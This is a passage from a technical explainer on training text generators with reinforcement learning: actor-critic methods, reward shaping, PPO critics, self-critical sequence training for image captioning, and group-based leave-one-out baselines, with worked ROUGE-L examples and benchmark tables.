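The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The proof of the theorem starts from the probability of a text, which is a product with one factor per word. Differentiating the product gives one term for each position *t*. In that term, the words before *t* form an ordinary sampled prefix, and averaging the rewards over everything after *t* gives *Q*. Rewards from before *t* drop out, as a baseline does, because they are the same for every next word.

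REINFORCE simplifies this formula by replacing the sum over all words with the one word it sampled, and the value of that word with the reward that followed in a single sample.

The policy from the previous section has written "the cat sat on" and gives "the" a probability of 0.6, "a" 0.3 and "piano" 0.1, with "mat" certain to follow. If ROUGE-L is the only reward, the values of these three words are 1, 0.833 and 0.833. With a softmax output, the inner sum changes each word's logit by the word's probability times the gap between its value and the average value, 0.933. The changes are +0.040, −0.030 and −0.010. These changes equal the average REINFORCE update, but the policy now gets them every time it reaches this prefix, whichever word it draws. Some noise remains because the prefix itself is a random sample.

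This requires exact values. A trained critic makes errors, and they go straight into the gradient. If it gave "piano" a value of 2, which no real ROUGE-L score can reach, the changes would be −0.030, −0.065 and +0.095, and the policy would learn to write "the cat sat on piano mat". Drawing more samples wouldn't help, since the error is the same in all of them. Actor-critic training therefore introduces bias in exchange for lower variance. Bahdanau and colleagues also tested a compromise, REINFORCE-critic, which keeps the actual reward and uses the critic's estimates only as a baseline, so the critic's errors add noise but no bias.

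The critic receives the reference translation as an input, which makes prediction easier. It can use information that the actor will never have because it is needed only during training. The reference also lets the critic provide a training signal after the actor's text has departed from the reference. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the actor has written "I took a walk", a good critic would give a second "walk" a low value. In one reported example, the reference ends with "I want to talk about" and the actor wrote "i want to tell you about here". At the position of "tell", the critic gave its highest value to "talk".

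### Rewards along the way

A single score at the end gives the critic little to learn from. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore scored every prefix of the sampled text and rewarded each word with the change in score it caused, a technique called reward shaping. Their score was a smoothed BLEU multiplied by the length of the reference. The table applies the same idea, using ROUGE-L, to candidate A, "the cat sat on a mat".

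| | the | cat | sat | on | a | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the prefix | 0.286 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.727 | 0.833 |
| Reward for the word | +0.286 | +0.214 | +0.167 | +0.133 | −0.073 | +0.106 |

The rewards add up to 0.833, the score of the whole sentence, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best. At any position, the reward still to come equals the final score minus the score of the prefix. The prefix score doesn't depend on the next word, so subtracting it has the same effect as a baseline.

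Shaping also helps with candidate C, "the cat sat on the mat and the". Its score of 0.857 is above the four candidates' average, so REINFORCE with that average as its baseline makes the two stray words at the end more likely. With shaping, "and" gets a reward of −0.077 and the final "the" gets −0.066, so training each word only on the rewards from that word onward makes both less likely.

However, shaping only divides the metric's score among the words, and the resulting rewards can be misleading. In candidate B, the wrong word "dog" gets a reward of −0.036, about half the penalty for the harmless "a" in candidate A.

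### How the critic learns

The obvious training target for the critic is the Monte Carlo return, the reward that the sampled text actually went on to collect. This target is as noisy as the reward in REINFORCE. Temporal-difference learning instead takes the reward for one word and adds the critic's own prediction for the rest:

$$q_t = r_t + \sum_{a} p'(a \mid y_1, \dots, y_t, x)\; Q'(a \mid y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

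Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on a", and the policy ends it with "mat" 70% of the time and "rug" 30% of the time. The Monte Carlo target for "a" is 0.033 if the policy draws "mat" and −0.133 if it draws "rug". If the critic already predicts the last step well, the temporal-difference target is −0.017 in both cases, which is the correct average. If it doesn't, its error passes into the target for "a", and training can diverge.

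The primes in the formula mark slowly changing copies of the two networks. After each update, the copies move a small fraction of the way towards the current networks, one ten-thousandth in the translation experiments. The critic's copy, called the target critic, computes the targets, so the targets change slowly. The actor's copy, called the delayed actor, generates the sampled texts. This weakens the feedback loop that arises because each network learns from the other's output.

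Large vocabularies cause a separate problem. The critic assigns a value to every word, but training corrects only the value of the word that the actor drew. The values of the other 22,800 or so words in the English vocabulary go uncorrected, and some rare words received very high ones. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore penalized the spread of the values, measured as the sum of squared differences between each word's value and the vocabulary average.

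As with REINFORCE, the actor first trains with cross-entropy. A randomly initialized critic can't guide the actor, so the actor's weights then stay fixed while the critic learns to predict the scores of the actor's samples. After that, both networks train together.

### Results on spelling and translation

Bahdanau and colleagues first tested actor-critic training on a task with unlimited data. They replaced 30% or 50% of the characters in English text with random ones and trained small networks to restore the original. The reward was the negative of the character error rate. On 30-character strings with half the characters replaced, the error rate was 40.9% with cross-entropy, 37.6% with REINFORCE-critic and 37.0% with actor-critic training. Actor-critic training beat REINFORCE-critic in three of the four settings and practically tied with it in the fourth.

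For translation, they used the same 153,000 German–English sentence pairs as Ranzato and colleagues, and more than 12 million English–French pairs from the WMT14 evaluation campaign. The table gives BLEU scores on the test sets.

| Data | Training | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | Cross-entropy | 19.33 | 21.46 |
| | REINFORCE, linear baseline | 20.92 | 21.35 |
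| | Actor-critic | 21.66 | 22.45 |
| | REINFORCE-critic | 22.24 | 22.58 |
| English–French | Cross-entropy | 29.33 | 30.71 |
| | REINFORCE-critic plus cross-entropy | 29.83 | 30.37 |
| | Actor-critic plus cross-entropy | 30.85 | 31.13 |

On German–English translation, adding a critic to plain REINFORCE gained 0.7 to 1.3 BLEU points under greedy decoding. The critic helped more as a baseline for REINFORCE than as a replacement for the reward, as in actor-critic training. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this was because the dataset was small. Training on sampled text acted as a regulariser, improving validation scores while slowing progress on the training data, and REINFORCE, the noisier method, benefited more. Actor-critic training fitted the training set much better than either version of REINFORCE. With a stronger encoder, the two methods that used the critic scored about the same,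 at 27.3 and 27.4.

English–French is the better test because overfitting matters less with 12 million examples. There, actor-critic training scored a full point higher than REINFORCE-critic. But its gain over cross-entropy shrank from 1.5 points with greedy decoding to 0.4 with beam search, where REINFORCE-critic scored below cross-entropy. Most of the greedy gain seems to come from correcting mistakes that beam search already avoids. The clearest practical benefit is that decoding takes less compute, since the actor-critic model with greedy decoding matched the cross-entropy model with beam search.

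### What the critic depends on

Bahdanau and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method one at a time on the German–English data. The table shows the best BLEU scores in the first ten epochs.

| Version | Training BLEU | Validation BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 33.73 | 23.16 |
| Target critic without delay | 9.59 | 8.14 |
| Monte Carlo targets | 23.2 | 16.36 |
| No penalty on the spread of values | 27.41 | 20.55 |
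| No reward shaping | 32.74 | 22.61 |
| No delayed actor | 32.9 | 22.88 |

Without a slowly changing target critic, the method didn't work at all. Temporal-difference targets and the penalty were also essential, though the penalty's exact weight hardly mattered, with validation scores between 23.10 and 23.16 for weights of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Reward shaping and the delayed actor each added about half a point or less. A critic therefore has more settings that can ruin training than an average of past rewards, which has almost none.

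The penalty greatly reduced the overvaluation of rare words but didn't eliminate it. The actor's probabilities also sometimes drifted towards zero and one until the gradient vanished, which can happen even with a perfect critic. If the policy gives "a" a probability of 0.99 and "the" 0.01, the logit of "the" rises by only 0.0017, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy. Adding the cross-entropy gradient at a tenth of its normal weight helped, and this combination had the lowest error rate in all four spelling settings. Bahdanau and colleagues still thought the problem needed more research.

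### PPO and the move away from critics

Critics remained common when researchers turned from overlap metrics to rewards based on human preferences. Summarisation researchers also used actor-critic training to select sentences, as "Does the text stay readable?" describes. The standard method for language models became PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can change the policy. Its critic is typically a copy of the language model with an output layer that produces a single number, according to Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*. That number is the value *V* of the current prefix, so PPO has no separate value for every next word and updates only the word it drew. It calculates the advantage with a formula called generalised advantage estimation:

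$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(y_1, \dots, y_t) - V(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The value after the last word is zero. Each δ measures how much a word raises or lowers the expected reward. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the result relies on the critic. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the actual reward minus the value of the prefix. This is REINFORCE with a learned baseline, and it is unbiased. With λ = 0, the result is that word's δ alone, so the critic's estimate one word later replaces the actual later rewards. A common choice is λ = 0.95.

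One reason to drop the critic was that using one doubled the memory and computing required, according to Mishra and colleagues. A smaller critic would need less of both, but in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) a single small critic did worse than one as large as the policy.

Other evidence suggested that a critic was unnecessary. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human preferences with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward fell steadily as λ decreased, so relying more on the critic made training worse. REINFORCE also beat PPO in every comparison, by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate. They argued that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few words at each step, so the gradient is already fairly stable and reducing its variance isn't worth the added bias. Many language-model trainers then switched to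 methods that compare several samples for one input, which are covered in "Is it better to compare several samples with one another?"

### Pretrained critics in 2025 and 2026

Interest in critics revived when models began to write answers thousands of tokens long. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that PPO made a model's answers to AIME problems shorter and worse. They traced this to the critic's starting weights, which came from a reward model trained to score complete answers. Such a critic gives low values to early prefixes because they are incomplete. Its values then rise as the text grows, whatever the text contains. Early tokens therefore get advantages that are too high, which favours short answers.

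The remedy resembled the second training stage from 2016. They kept the policy fixed and trained the critic on the answers it produced until the critic's predictions were good. They also gave the critic Monte Carlo targets and kept λ below 1 only for the policy. With both changes, the AIME score rose from 5.6 to 41.9, compared with 35.8 for GRPO, which has no critic. Setting λ to 1 for the policy as well reduced the score to 29.4, so the unbiased setting that worked best for Ahmadian and colleagues did worse here.

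The success of Monte Carlo targets seems to contradict the 2016 ablation, in which using them lowered BLEU by almost seven points. Text length probably explains part of the difference. With λ = 0.95, a final reward has only 0.6% of its weight left 100 tokens earlier, but 36% left 20 tokens earlier, so a target that relies on later predictions loses much less of the reward in a short translation. The modern critic also starts from a large language model and predicts one value per prefix, whereas the 2016 critic was a small network that predicted a value for every word in the vocabulary.

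*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combined a pretrained critic with several other improvements and scored 60 on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 50 for DAPO, a strong method without a critic. Without pretraining the critic, the score dropped to 11. The critic doesn't account for all of VAPO's lead over DAPO, because VAPO also trained on correct answers with cross-entropy, and removing that reduced its score to 54. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) had found that the critic's starting weights made little difference to PPO's final results, though it recommended pretraining the critic for stability. So good starting weights seem to matter much more for long reasoning than they did for human-preference training in 2023.

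Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran larger tests in *S3AC*, pretraining critics on answers from policies of different strengths. The initial policy's answers alone were poor training data, since only 5% of those longer than 24,000 tokens were correct. On a model with 397 billion parameters, the average score over five benchmarks was 87.3 with the critic and 85.1 with an improved version of GRPO. On a 35-billion-parameter model, the averages over seven benchmarks were 80.5 and 76.4, but in this test the critic also selected the training problems. With randomly selected problems, the average with the critic was 79.0. Each step took 27–40% longer with the critic. Shen and colleagues didn't systematically repeat the runs with different random seeds.

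A critic is most useful when training is limited to one sample per input, because there are no other samples whose rewards can be averaged for comparison. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used a critic and one sample per problem to train a model to solve mathematics problems using Python. The model scored 97.3 on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 79.8 when a running average of each problem's recent rewards replaced the critic. The method was also used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

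Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, reproduced this method without the pretraining. After ten warm-up steps, the critic's predictions were still worse than always guessing the average return. On mathematics problems answered in a single text, the model scored 9.9 percentage points below GRPO after 100 steps and 1.7 below after 500. On problems that required repeated use of a Python interpreter, it went from 6.0 points below to 1.4 above. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to task structure. They argue that a critic can separate a good plan from a later mistake in a long series of actions, but that there is less to separate within one solution. A 20-word translation has even less internal structure, so these gains may not carry over to training on BLEU.

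The 2016 idea of showing the critic the reference may carry over better. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that such a critic adds no bias when used as a baseline, because a fixed reference doesn't depend on the word the policy is about to draw. They set λ to 1, as in REINFORCE-critic, and gave the critic the correct answers to reasoning tasks, or other sampled answers with their rewards. This critic beat an ordinary one in all four experiments, with two or three runs per method. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where a critic without the solution has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a move. In translation, the reference is always available during training because computing BLEU requires it.

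## How does self-critical training do without a critic?

A critic predicts how well the policy will score, and a badly trained critic can ruin the training run. Self-critical sequence training (SCST), which Rennie and colleagues developed for image captioning, measures this score instead. The policy generates a second caption for the same image by greedy decoding, and that caption's score becomes the baseline. The rest of the method is ordinary REINFORCE.

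### One training step

SCST starts from a network already trained with cross-entropy. For each image, the training program then takes five steps:

1. It samples a caption from the policy.
2. It decodes a second caption greedily.
3. It scores both captions against the references, usually with CIDEr-D.
4. It subtracts the greedy caption's score from the sampled caption's score, which gives the advantage.
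5. It multiplies the gradient of the sampled caption's log-probability by the advantage and updates the weights.

Training makes a sampled caption more likely if it scores higher than the greedy caption and less likely if it scores lower. If the two score the same, the image has no effect on the update. This always happens when the captions are identical, so the training signal weakens as the policy becomes more certain.

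The greedy caption depends on the image and the weights but not on the sampled words, so the proof for baselines applies and the gradient estimate stays unbiased. Other samples for the same image are also valid baselines, which makes it possible to test whether greedy decoding matters. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, replaced the greedy caption with a second random sample, and the CIDEr score fell from 122.7 to 122.1. Luo attributes the drop to the noise in a single random score as an estimate of the expected reward; the greedy score is biased but steadier. The evidence is weak, because the 0.6-point drop is no larger than the range over five SCST runs in another of Luo's experiments (127.0 to 127.6).

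Self-critical training needs one extra forward pass, in which the network writes the greedy caption without computing gradients. A critic needs its own backpropagation, which usually takes longer. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured both times while using the greedy baseline to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on human preferences. They compared it with PPO, which uses a critic, on four GPUs with the same memory-saving technique. Generating the sampled and greedy texts took 10.6 seconds per iteration, compared with 5.1 seconds for PPO, which needs only the sampled text. But backpropagation took 25.8 seconds instead of 52.9, and a full epoch took 2.8 hours instead of 6.0.

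SCST has the same expected update as REINFORCE with any other valid baseline, so it still maximises the average score of random samples, and the greedy caption affects only the noise in the updates. Rennie and colleagues overstated the effect when they argued that SCST forces the policy to improve under the decoding method used at test time. Their argument was that a sample must score higher than the test-time output to gain probability. Their own results are consistent with the weaker effect. If SCST adapted the policy specifically to greedy decoding, beam search should help it less than it helps other versions of REINFORCE. Instead, policy-gradient training reduced the benefit of beam search whatever the baseline was. For their best attention models, beam search added 1.5 CIDEr points after cross-entropy training, 0.3 after SCST, 0.3 after REINFORCE without a baseline and 0.1 after REINFORCE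 with a learned one.

### The four candidates with a greedy baseline

In the earlier example with the reference "the cat sat on the mat", suppose greedy decoding produces candidate A, "the cat sat on a mat". The table compares the ROUGE-L advantages with the greedy output's score as the baseline to those under the mean baseline.

| Sampled sentence | ROUGE-L | Advantage, mean baseline | Advantage, greedy baseline |
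|---|---|---|---|
| A: the cat sat on a mat | 0.833 | +0.119 | 0 |
| B: the dog sat on the mat | 0.833 | +0.119 | 0 |
| C: the cat sat on the mat and the | 0.857 | +0.143 | +0.024 |
| D: a cat lay on a rug | 0.333 | −0.381 | −0.500 |

Only C, the sentence with the broken ending, has a positive advantage. A and B still gain probability, but only when the policy draws D, because the probability D loses goes to the other three. A baseline can't fix a faulty metric, and Rennie and colleagues ran into a similar loophole with unfinished captions, which the section "Does the text stay readable?" covers.

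With all four sentences equally likely, the total variance of the update is about 0.035, much closer to the 0.024 with the mean baseline than to the 0.407 without a baseline. Even if D, the worst sentence, were the greedy output, the variance would be only 0.133. *VGAS* (2026), a paper on steering diffusion models towards a reward, derives from an older theorem the general rule that a constant baseline reduces variance if it lies between zero and twice the optimal baseline. In this example the upper limit is 1.43, which is above the maximum ROUGE-L score of 1.

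However, a greedy score can exceed the limit when random samples are much worse than the greedy text. If samples average 0.3 and the optimal baseline is close to that average, a greedy score of 0.8 makes the gradient noisier than no baseline would. For a choice between two options with positive rewards, the *ReMax* paper proves that the greedy baseline reduces variance as long as the better option has a probability of at most 0.5. Above 0.5, the greedy baseline can increase variance. Suppose the better option has a probability of 0.9 and a reward of 1, and the other has a reward close to zero. The optimal baseline is then about 0.1, and the greedy baseline of 1 raises the variance about 80-fold compared with no baseline. Using the mean reward of 0.9 as the baseline is almost as bad. Caption scores are rarely split this sharply between high and near-zero values.

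### Results on MSCOCO

Rennie and colleagues trained on about 113,000 MSCOCO images with five reference captions each and tested on 5,000 others. Their simplest model received each image as one fixed list of numbers. The table shows this model's scores under greedy decoding, with CIDEr as the reward in the last three rows.

| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.9 | 28.6 |
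| MIXER without a baseline | 101.9 | 30.9 |
| MIXER with its learned baseline | 104.9 | 31.7 |
| SCST | 106.3 | 31.9 |

SCST gained 15.4 CIDEr points over cross-entropy training, but 11.0 of those came from training on the metric without a baseline. Adding a learned baseline gained another 3.0, and replacing it with the score of the model's greedy output gained the last 1.4.

"Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning" also compares the methods on an attention model, which reweights 196 image regions for each word, using four random seeds per method. REINFORCE averaged 110.4 CIDEr without a baseline and 113.2 with a learned one, while SCST averaged 113.8, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5. SCST's advantage over the learned baseline was statistically significant on every metric except ROUGE-L, but only at a lenient 10% threshold. So the greedy baseline is at least as good as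 a learned one on this task, and it needs no training or tuning.

The gain over cross-entropy is harder to interpret for this attention model. Its cross-entropy version scored only 97.9 because Rennie and colleagues stopped that stage early so that the policy would explore more. A second attention model, for which they didn't stop that stage early, rose from 99.0 to 111.3.

The measured variance of the gradient was generally lower with SCST than with the learned baseline, except in the first epoch, when it was much higher. At that stage most sampled captions scored well below the greedy one, and a greedy baseline works badly under those conditions. As training makes the policy more certain, samples resemble the greedy caption more closely and the gap in scores presumably shrinks.

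On the official MSCOCO evaluation server, which scores captions against hidden references, a combination of four SCST-trained attention models raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7. The other records rose less: BLEU-4 from 34.3 to 35.2 and METEOR from 26.6 to 27.0. The previous record-holder was a different system, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SCST. A comparison on the 5,000 test images used the same architecture and beam search throughout. There, a combination of four models had a CIDEr score of 104.7 after cross-entropy training, 116.7 with a learned baseline and 117.5 with SCST.

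Rennie and colleagues read the captions and found that all their systems performed about equally well on ordinary MSCOCO images but differed on pictures of objects in unusual places, such as a boat beside a building. The cross-entropy attention models captioned that picture "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it", and the SCST versions "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". The average probability per word (a geometric mean) was 29% for the first caption and 82% for the second. But SCST also made the simplest models more confident when they were wrong. Their SCST caption for the same picture was "a statue of a man on a bike with a building", at 69% per word, while their cross-entropy caption mentioned parked bikes, at 37%. These are selected examples, and the section "Does the text stay faithful to its source?" covers systematic counts of mentioned objects that aren't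 in the image.

### Training on one metric and testing on the others

Rennie and colleagues trained the simplest model on each of four metrics in turn and scored every version on all of them.

| Scored on | Cross-entropy training | Trained on CIDEr | Trained on BLEU | Trained on ROUGE-L | Trained on METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | 106.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU-4 | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
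| ROUGE-L | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 25.9 |

Each version scored best on the metric it was trained on, as in the MIXER experiments on headlines. Training on CIDEr worked best overall because it raised all four scores substantially. Training on METEOR worked worst, raising the METEOR score by only 1.8 points while lowering CIDEr by 10.4 and BLEU-4 by 3.3. METEOR's heavy weight on recall may be the reason, since a policy can raise recall by adding words, which the other metrics penalize more. Rennie and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

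"Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning" also reports training on several metrics at once, but this didn't improve on the overall results of training on CIDEr alone. Adding models trained on BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR to a combination of CIDEr-trained models didn't help much either, because any substantial gain on another metric came with a larger loss on CIDEr. Most of the paper's experiments therefore used CIDEr.

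The table is good evidence that CIDEr is harder to exploit than METEOR, but weaker evidence that the captions themselves improved. All four metrics count matches with the same references, so a policy that learns the most common phrasing in those references could raise all four scores.

### Credit for individual words

SCST gives every word in a caption the same advantage, so it shares REINFORCE's problem of penalizing correct words for one mistake. Rennie and colleagues tried two variants that use greedy decoding to judge words separately. Time-dependent SCST computes a new baseline for each word by keeping the sampled words before it, completing the caption greedily and scoring the result. The other variant, "True" SCST, also replaces the sampled caption's score. In its simplest form, it completes the caption greedily once before and once after the word is added, and uses the difference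 between the two scores as the word's advantage.

Suppose greedy decoding would produce the reference, "the cat sat on the mat", and the policy samples "the cat sat on a mat". After "the cat sat on a", greedy decoding would continue with "mat". The ROUGE-L advantages are then:

| | the | cat | sat | on | a | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCST | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.167 |
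| Time-dependent SCST | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.167 | 0 |
| "True" SCST | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.167 | 0 |

Time-dependent SCST stops penalizing words that come after the mistake. Its gradient estimate is still unbiased because each word's baseline depends only on earlier words. "True" SCST puts the whole penalty on "a", as an ideal critic would, but it introduces bias because the score of a greedy completion isn't the average score the policy would get by sampling the rest.

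Neither variant brought a significant gain on MSCOCO. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, had more success by dividing each caption into blocks of *n* words. All the words in a block shared one advantage, the change in estimated score from the start of the block to its end. Blocks of one word give the simplest version of "True" SCST, and a single block covering the whole caption gives plain SCST. They estimated the scores from either one greedy completion or the average of five random ones.

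| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 102.1 | 31.7 |
| SCST | 112.7 | 34.6 |
| Blocks of 4 words, greedy completion | 114.5 | 34.8 |
| Blocks of 2 words, greedy completion | 114.6 | 34.8 |
| Single words, greedy completion | 115.1 | 34.5 |
| Single words, five random completions | 115.4 | 35.1 |

All of Gao and colleagues' variants beat SCST on CIDEr, by 1.3 to 2.7 points, but BLEU-4 hardly changed. They expected blocks of intermediate length to work best, since longer blocks give a clearer difference in score while shorter ones assign credit more precisely. Two-word blocks scored highest on several metrics, but single-word blocks scored higher on CIDEr, the training metric. They did not report how much results varied across random seeds. On the official server, a combination of four of their models scored 112.6, while four SCST-trained models with the same architecture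 had scored 112.3.

Giving each word separate credit thus brought at most a small improvement and took much more computation. A 16-word caption needs about 16 greedy completions, or 80 random ones, whereas SCST needs only one greedy caption. The gain is probably small because captions are short, and one score shared among ten words is already fairly informative. Averaging the scores of several sampled captions is simpler and brought gains of similar size, as "Is it better to compare several samples with one another?" describes.

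### From captioning to language models

By 2020, SCST was the standard way to train captioning models, according to Luo, who also lists work applying it to video captioning, reading comprehension, summarisation and speech recognition. Researchers only had to change the reward for each task. For summarisation they used ROUGE, and the section "Does the text stay readable?" covers how this affected the writing.

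ReMax brought the greedy baseline to language-model training in 2023, replacing the caption metric with a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. These rewards varied between prompts from about −8 to +8, even after an epoch of training. Subtracting the greedy answer's reward puts them on a comparable scale. ReMax and PPO reached the same average reward, 5.13. When GPT-4 compared their answers to 805 questions, it preferred ReMax in 63.6% of the cases where it chose a winner. ReMax's answers to the preference dataset's test prompts were about a third longer, which may explain part of that preference. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) groups ReMax with GRPO as methods that score complete answers and differ slightly in their baselines.

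*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (Liang, 2025) describes cross-entropy training followed by SCST as still the usual recipe for captioning. On MSCOCO, SCST raised the CIDEr score of Liang's small model from 84.3 to 97.6, but METEOR only from 23.7 to 23.8. On Flickr8k, with just 8,000 images, CIDEr rose from 34.2 to 36.6 while METEOR fell from 17.2 to 16.4. Validation scores also collapsed suddenly in some SCST runs. Liang attributes this instability to two features of SCST: it relies on a single greedy caption, which may be poor if the model is weak, and it doesn't penalize drift from the starting policy. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

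Some researchers still call their training self-critical but no longer use the greedy caption's reward as the baseline. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) instead subtracts the mean reward of several captions. *Dual-Stream Collaborative Transformer for Image Captioning* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline, also with CIDEr-D as the reward.

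The original version of SCST is still used in specialised fields with small datasets. *HIMEC* (Ashraf, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) used it to describe changes between two satellite or aerial images of the same place. Training ran for 40 epochs with cross-entropy and 10 with SCST, on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory. CIDEr was 137.7 in a single cross-entropy run and averaged 142.8 over three SCST runs, and BLEU-4 rose from 41.6 to 49.0. Competing systems scored much higher on BLEU-4, from 56 to 67, partly because the HIMEC model reused a few sentence templates. SCST is unlikely to be the main cause of this gap, since the cross-entropy version scored even lower.

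Other recent captioning systems use overlap metrics as only one part of the reward, or not at all. *MGRL-RSCC* (2026), which also describes changes between aerial images, combines BLEU and CIDEr with rewards for correctly reporting whether anything changed and for details such as the number of houses. *Re$^3$Cap* (2026) compares its method with GRPO trained on several alternative rewards, one of which measures how well the caption matches the image and needs no reference caption.

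## Is it better to compare several samples with one another?

SCST compares each sampled caption with the greedy caption. Another option is to sample several texts for the same input and use the average score of the others as the baseline for each one, so training no longer needs greedy decoding. Captioning researchers tested this idea in 2020, and a later version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) became popular for training language models to reason.

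### A baseline made from the other samples

Mnih and Rezende (2016), in *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives*, trained models with hidden discrete variables and drew several samples for each data point. The simplest estimator multiplied the gradient of every sample by one shared number, so a poor sample in a good set received as much credit as a good one. Mnih and Rezende instead gave each sample its own baseline, calculated from the other samples. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) traces this approach back to a 2014 paper by Salimans and Knowles. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used it to train a network that outputs a short round trip through 20 points as a sequence.

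Suppose the policy draws *G* texts for one input and they receive the rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. The leave-one-out baseline for text *i* is the mean reward of the others, and the gradient estimate averages over all *G* texts:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j, \qquad \hat{g} = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - b_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The estimate is unbiased because the policy draws the texts independently and *b*ᵢ doesn't depend on text *i*. If the other texts are held fixed, *b*ᵢ is a constant, so the usual proof for baselines applies.

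Many methods subtract the mean of the whole group, including the text's own reward. This breaks the rule that a baseline mustn't depend on the sampled text, but the effect is easy to calculate. The reward of one text times the log-probability gradient of another averages zero, while a text's own reward times its own gradient averages ∇*J*. The group mean contains the text's own reward with a weight of 1/*G*, so subtracting the mean removes that fraction of the gradient:

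$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar{r})\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big] = \nabla_\theta J - \frac{1}{G}\nabla_\theta J = \frac{G-1}{G}\, \nabla_\theta J$$

The expected gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its size with five samples and to half with two. With one sample, it vanishes. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same factor for pass-or-fail rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows algebraically that the two kinds of advantage also differ by exactly this factor within every group. A higher learning rate makes up for the shrinkage, but Adam, a common optimiser, already largely cancels it by rescaling gradients by their recent size.

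### How large does the group need to be?

The mean of a few rewards is a noisy estimate. Mishra and colleagues prove that subtracting the group mean leaves advantages with (*G* − 1)/*G* times the variance of the rewards. The expected gradient shrinks too, so the variance must be corrected for scale. The corrected variance is *G*/(*G* − 1) times that of the rewards, or twice as large with two samples, 1.25 times with five and 1.07 times with 16. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) proposes reducing the remaining noise with shrinkage baselines, which use a standard statistical method of pulling a noisy average towards a steadier one.

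The four candidate sentences show how this compares with a greedy baseline. As before, the policy gives each sentence a probability of 0.25, and the reward is ROUGE-L. The table gives the total variance of the logit update, multiplied by the number of sampled sentences to remove the benefit of averaging over more samples.

| Baseline | Variance per sampled sentence |
|---|---|
| Mean of 1 other sample | 0.073 |
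| Mean of 3 other samples | 0.040 |
| Mean of 4 other samples | 0.036 |
| Mean of 15 other samples | 0.027 |
| Exact mean reward | 0.024 |
| Greedy output is A (score 0.833) | 0.035 |
| Greedy output is D (score 0.333) | 0.133 |

The score of a single other sample is a worse baseline than the score of a typical greedy output, while the average score of four others is about as good as the greedy score. The group average is safer because it doesn't depend on the quality of one greedy output. Beyond about five samples per input, a better baseline can reduce the noise only a little further. Larger groups still reduce noise by averaging over more samples, but training on more inputs at a time would also do this.

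### Luo's test on captions

Luo replaced SCST's greedy baseline with the leave-one-out baseline. Both versions started from cross-entropy training and drew five captions per image with CIDEr as the reward, so they differed only in the baseline. The table gives their CIDEr scores on the MSCOCO test images with beam search.

| Captioning model | Greedy baseline (SCST) | Leave-one-out baseline |
|---|---|---|
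| Image as one fixed list of numbers | 104.5 | 105.3 |
| Attention over image regions | 117.4 | 119.5 |
| Attention over detected objects | 122.7 | 123.9 |
| Transformer | 126.6 | 129.6 |

The leave-one-out baseline raised the score of all four models, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. To check that this wasn't due to chance, Luo trained the object-attention model from five random seeds, with larger batches and for longer. The average score rose from 127.3 to 127.9, and every seed improved, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. BLEU-4 rose by only 0.1 on average, and METEOR didn't change. The gradient's variance was also lower after every epoch that Luo measured.

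The improvement is real but small, at least for the one model with repeated runs. Training also becomes slightly faster because it no longer needs greedy decoding. In Luo's other experiment, a single extra sample did worse than the greedy caption, which is consistent with the variances in the table above.

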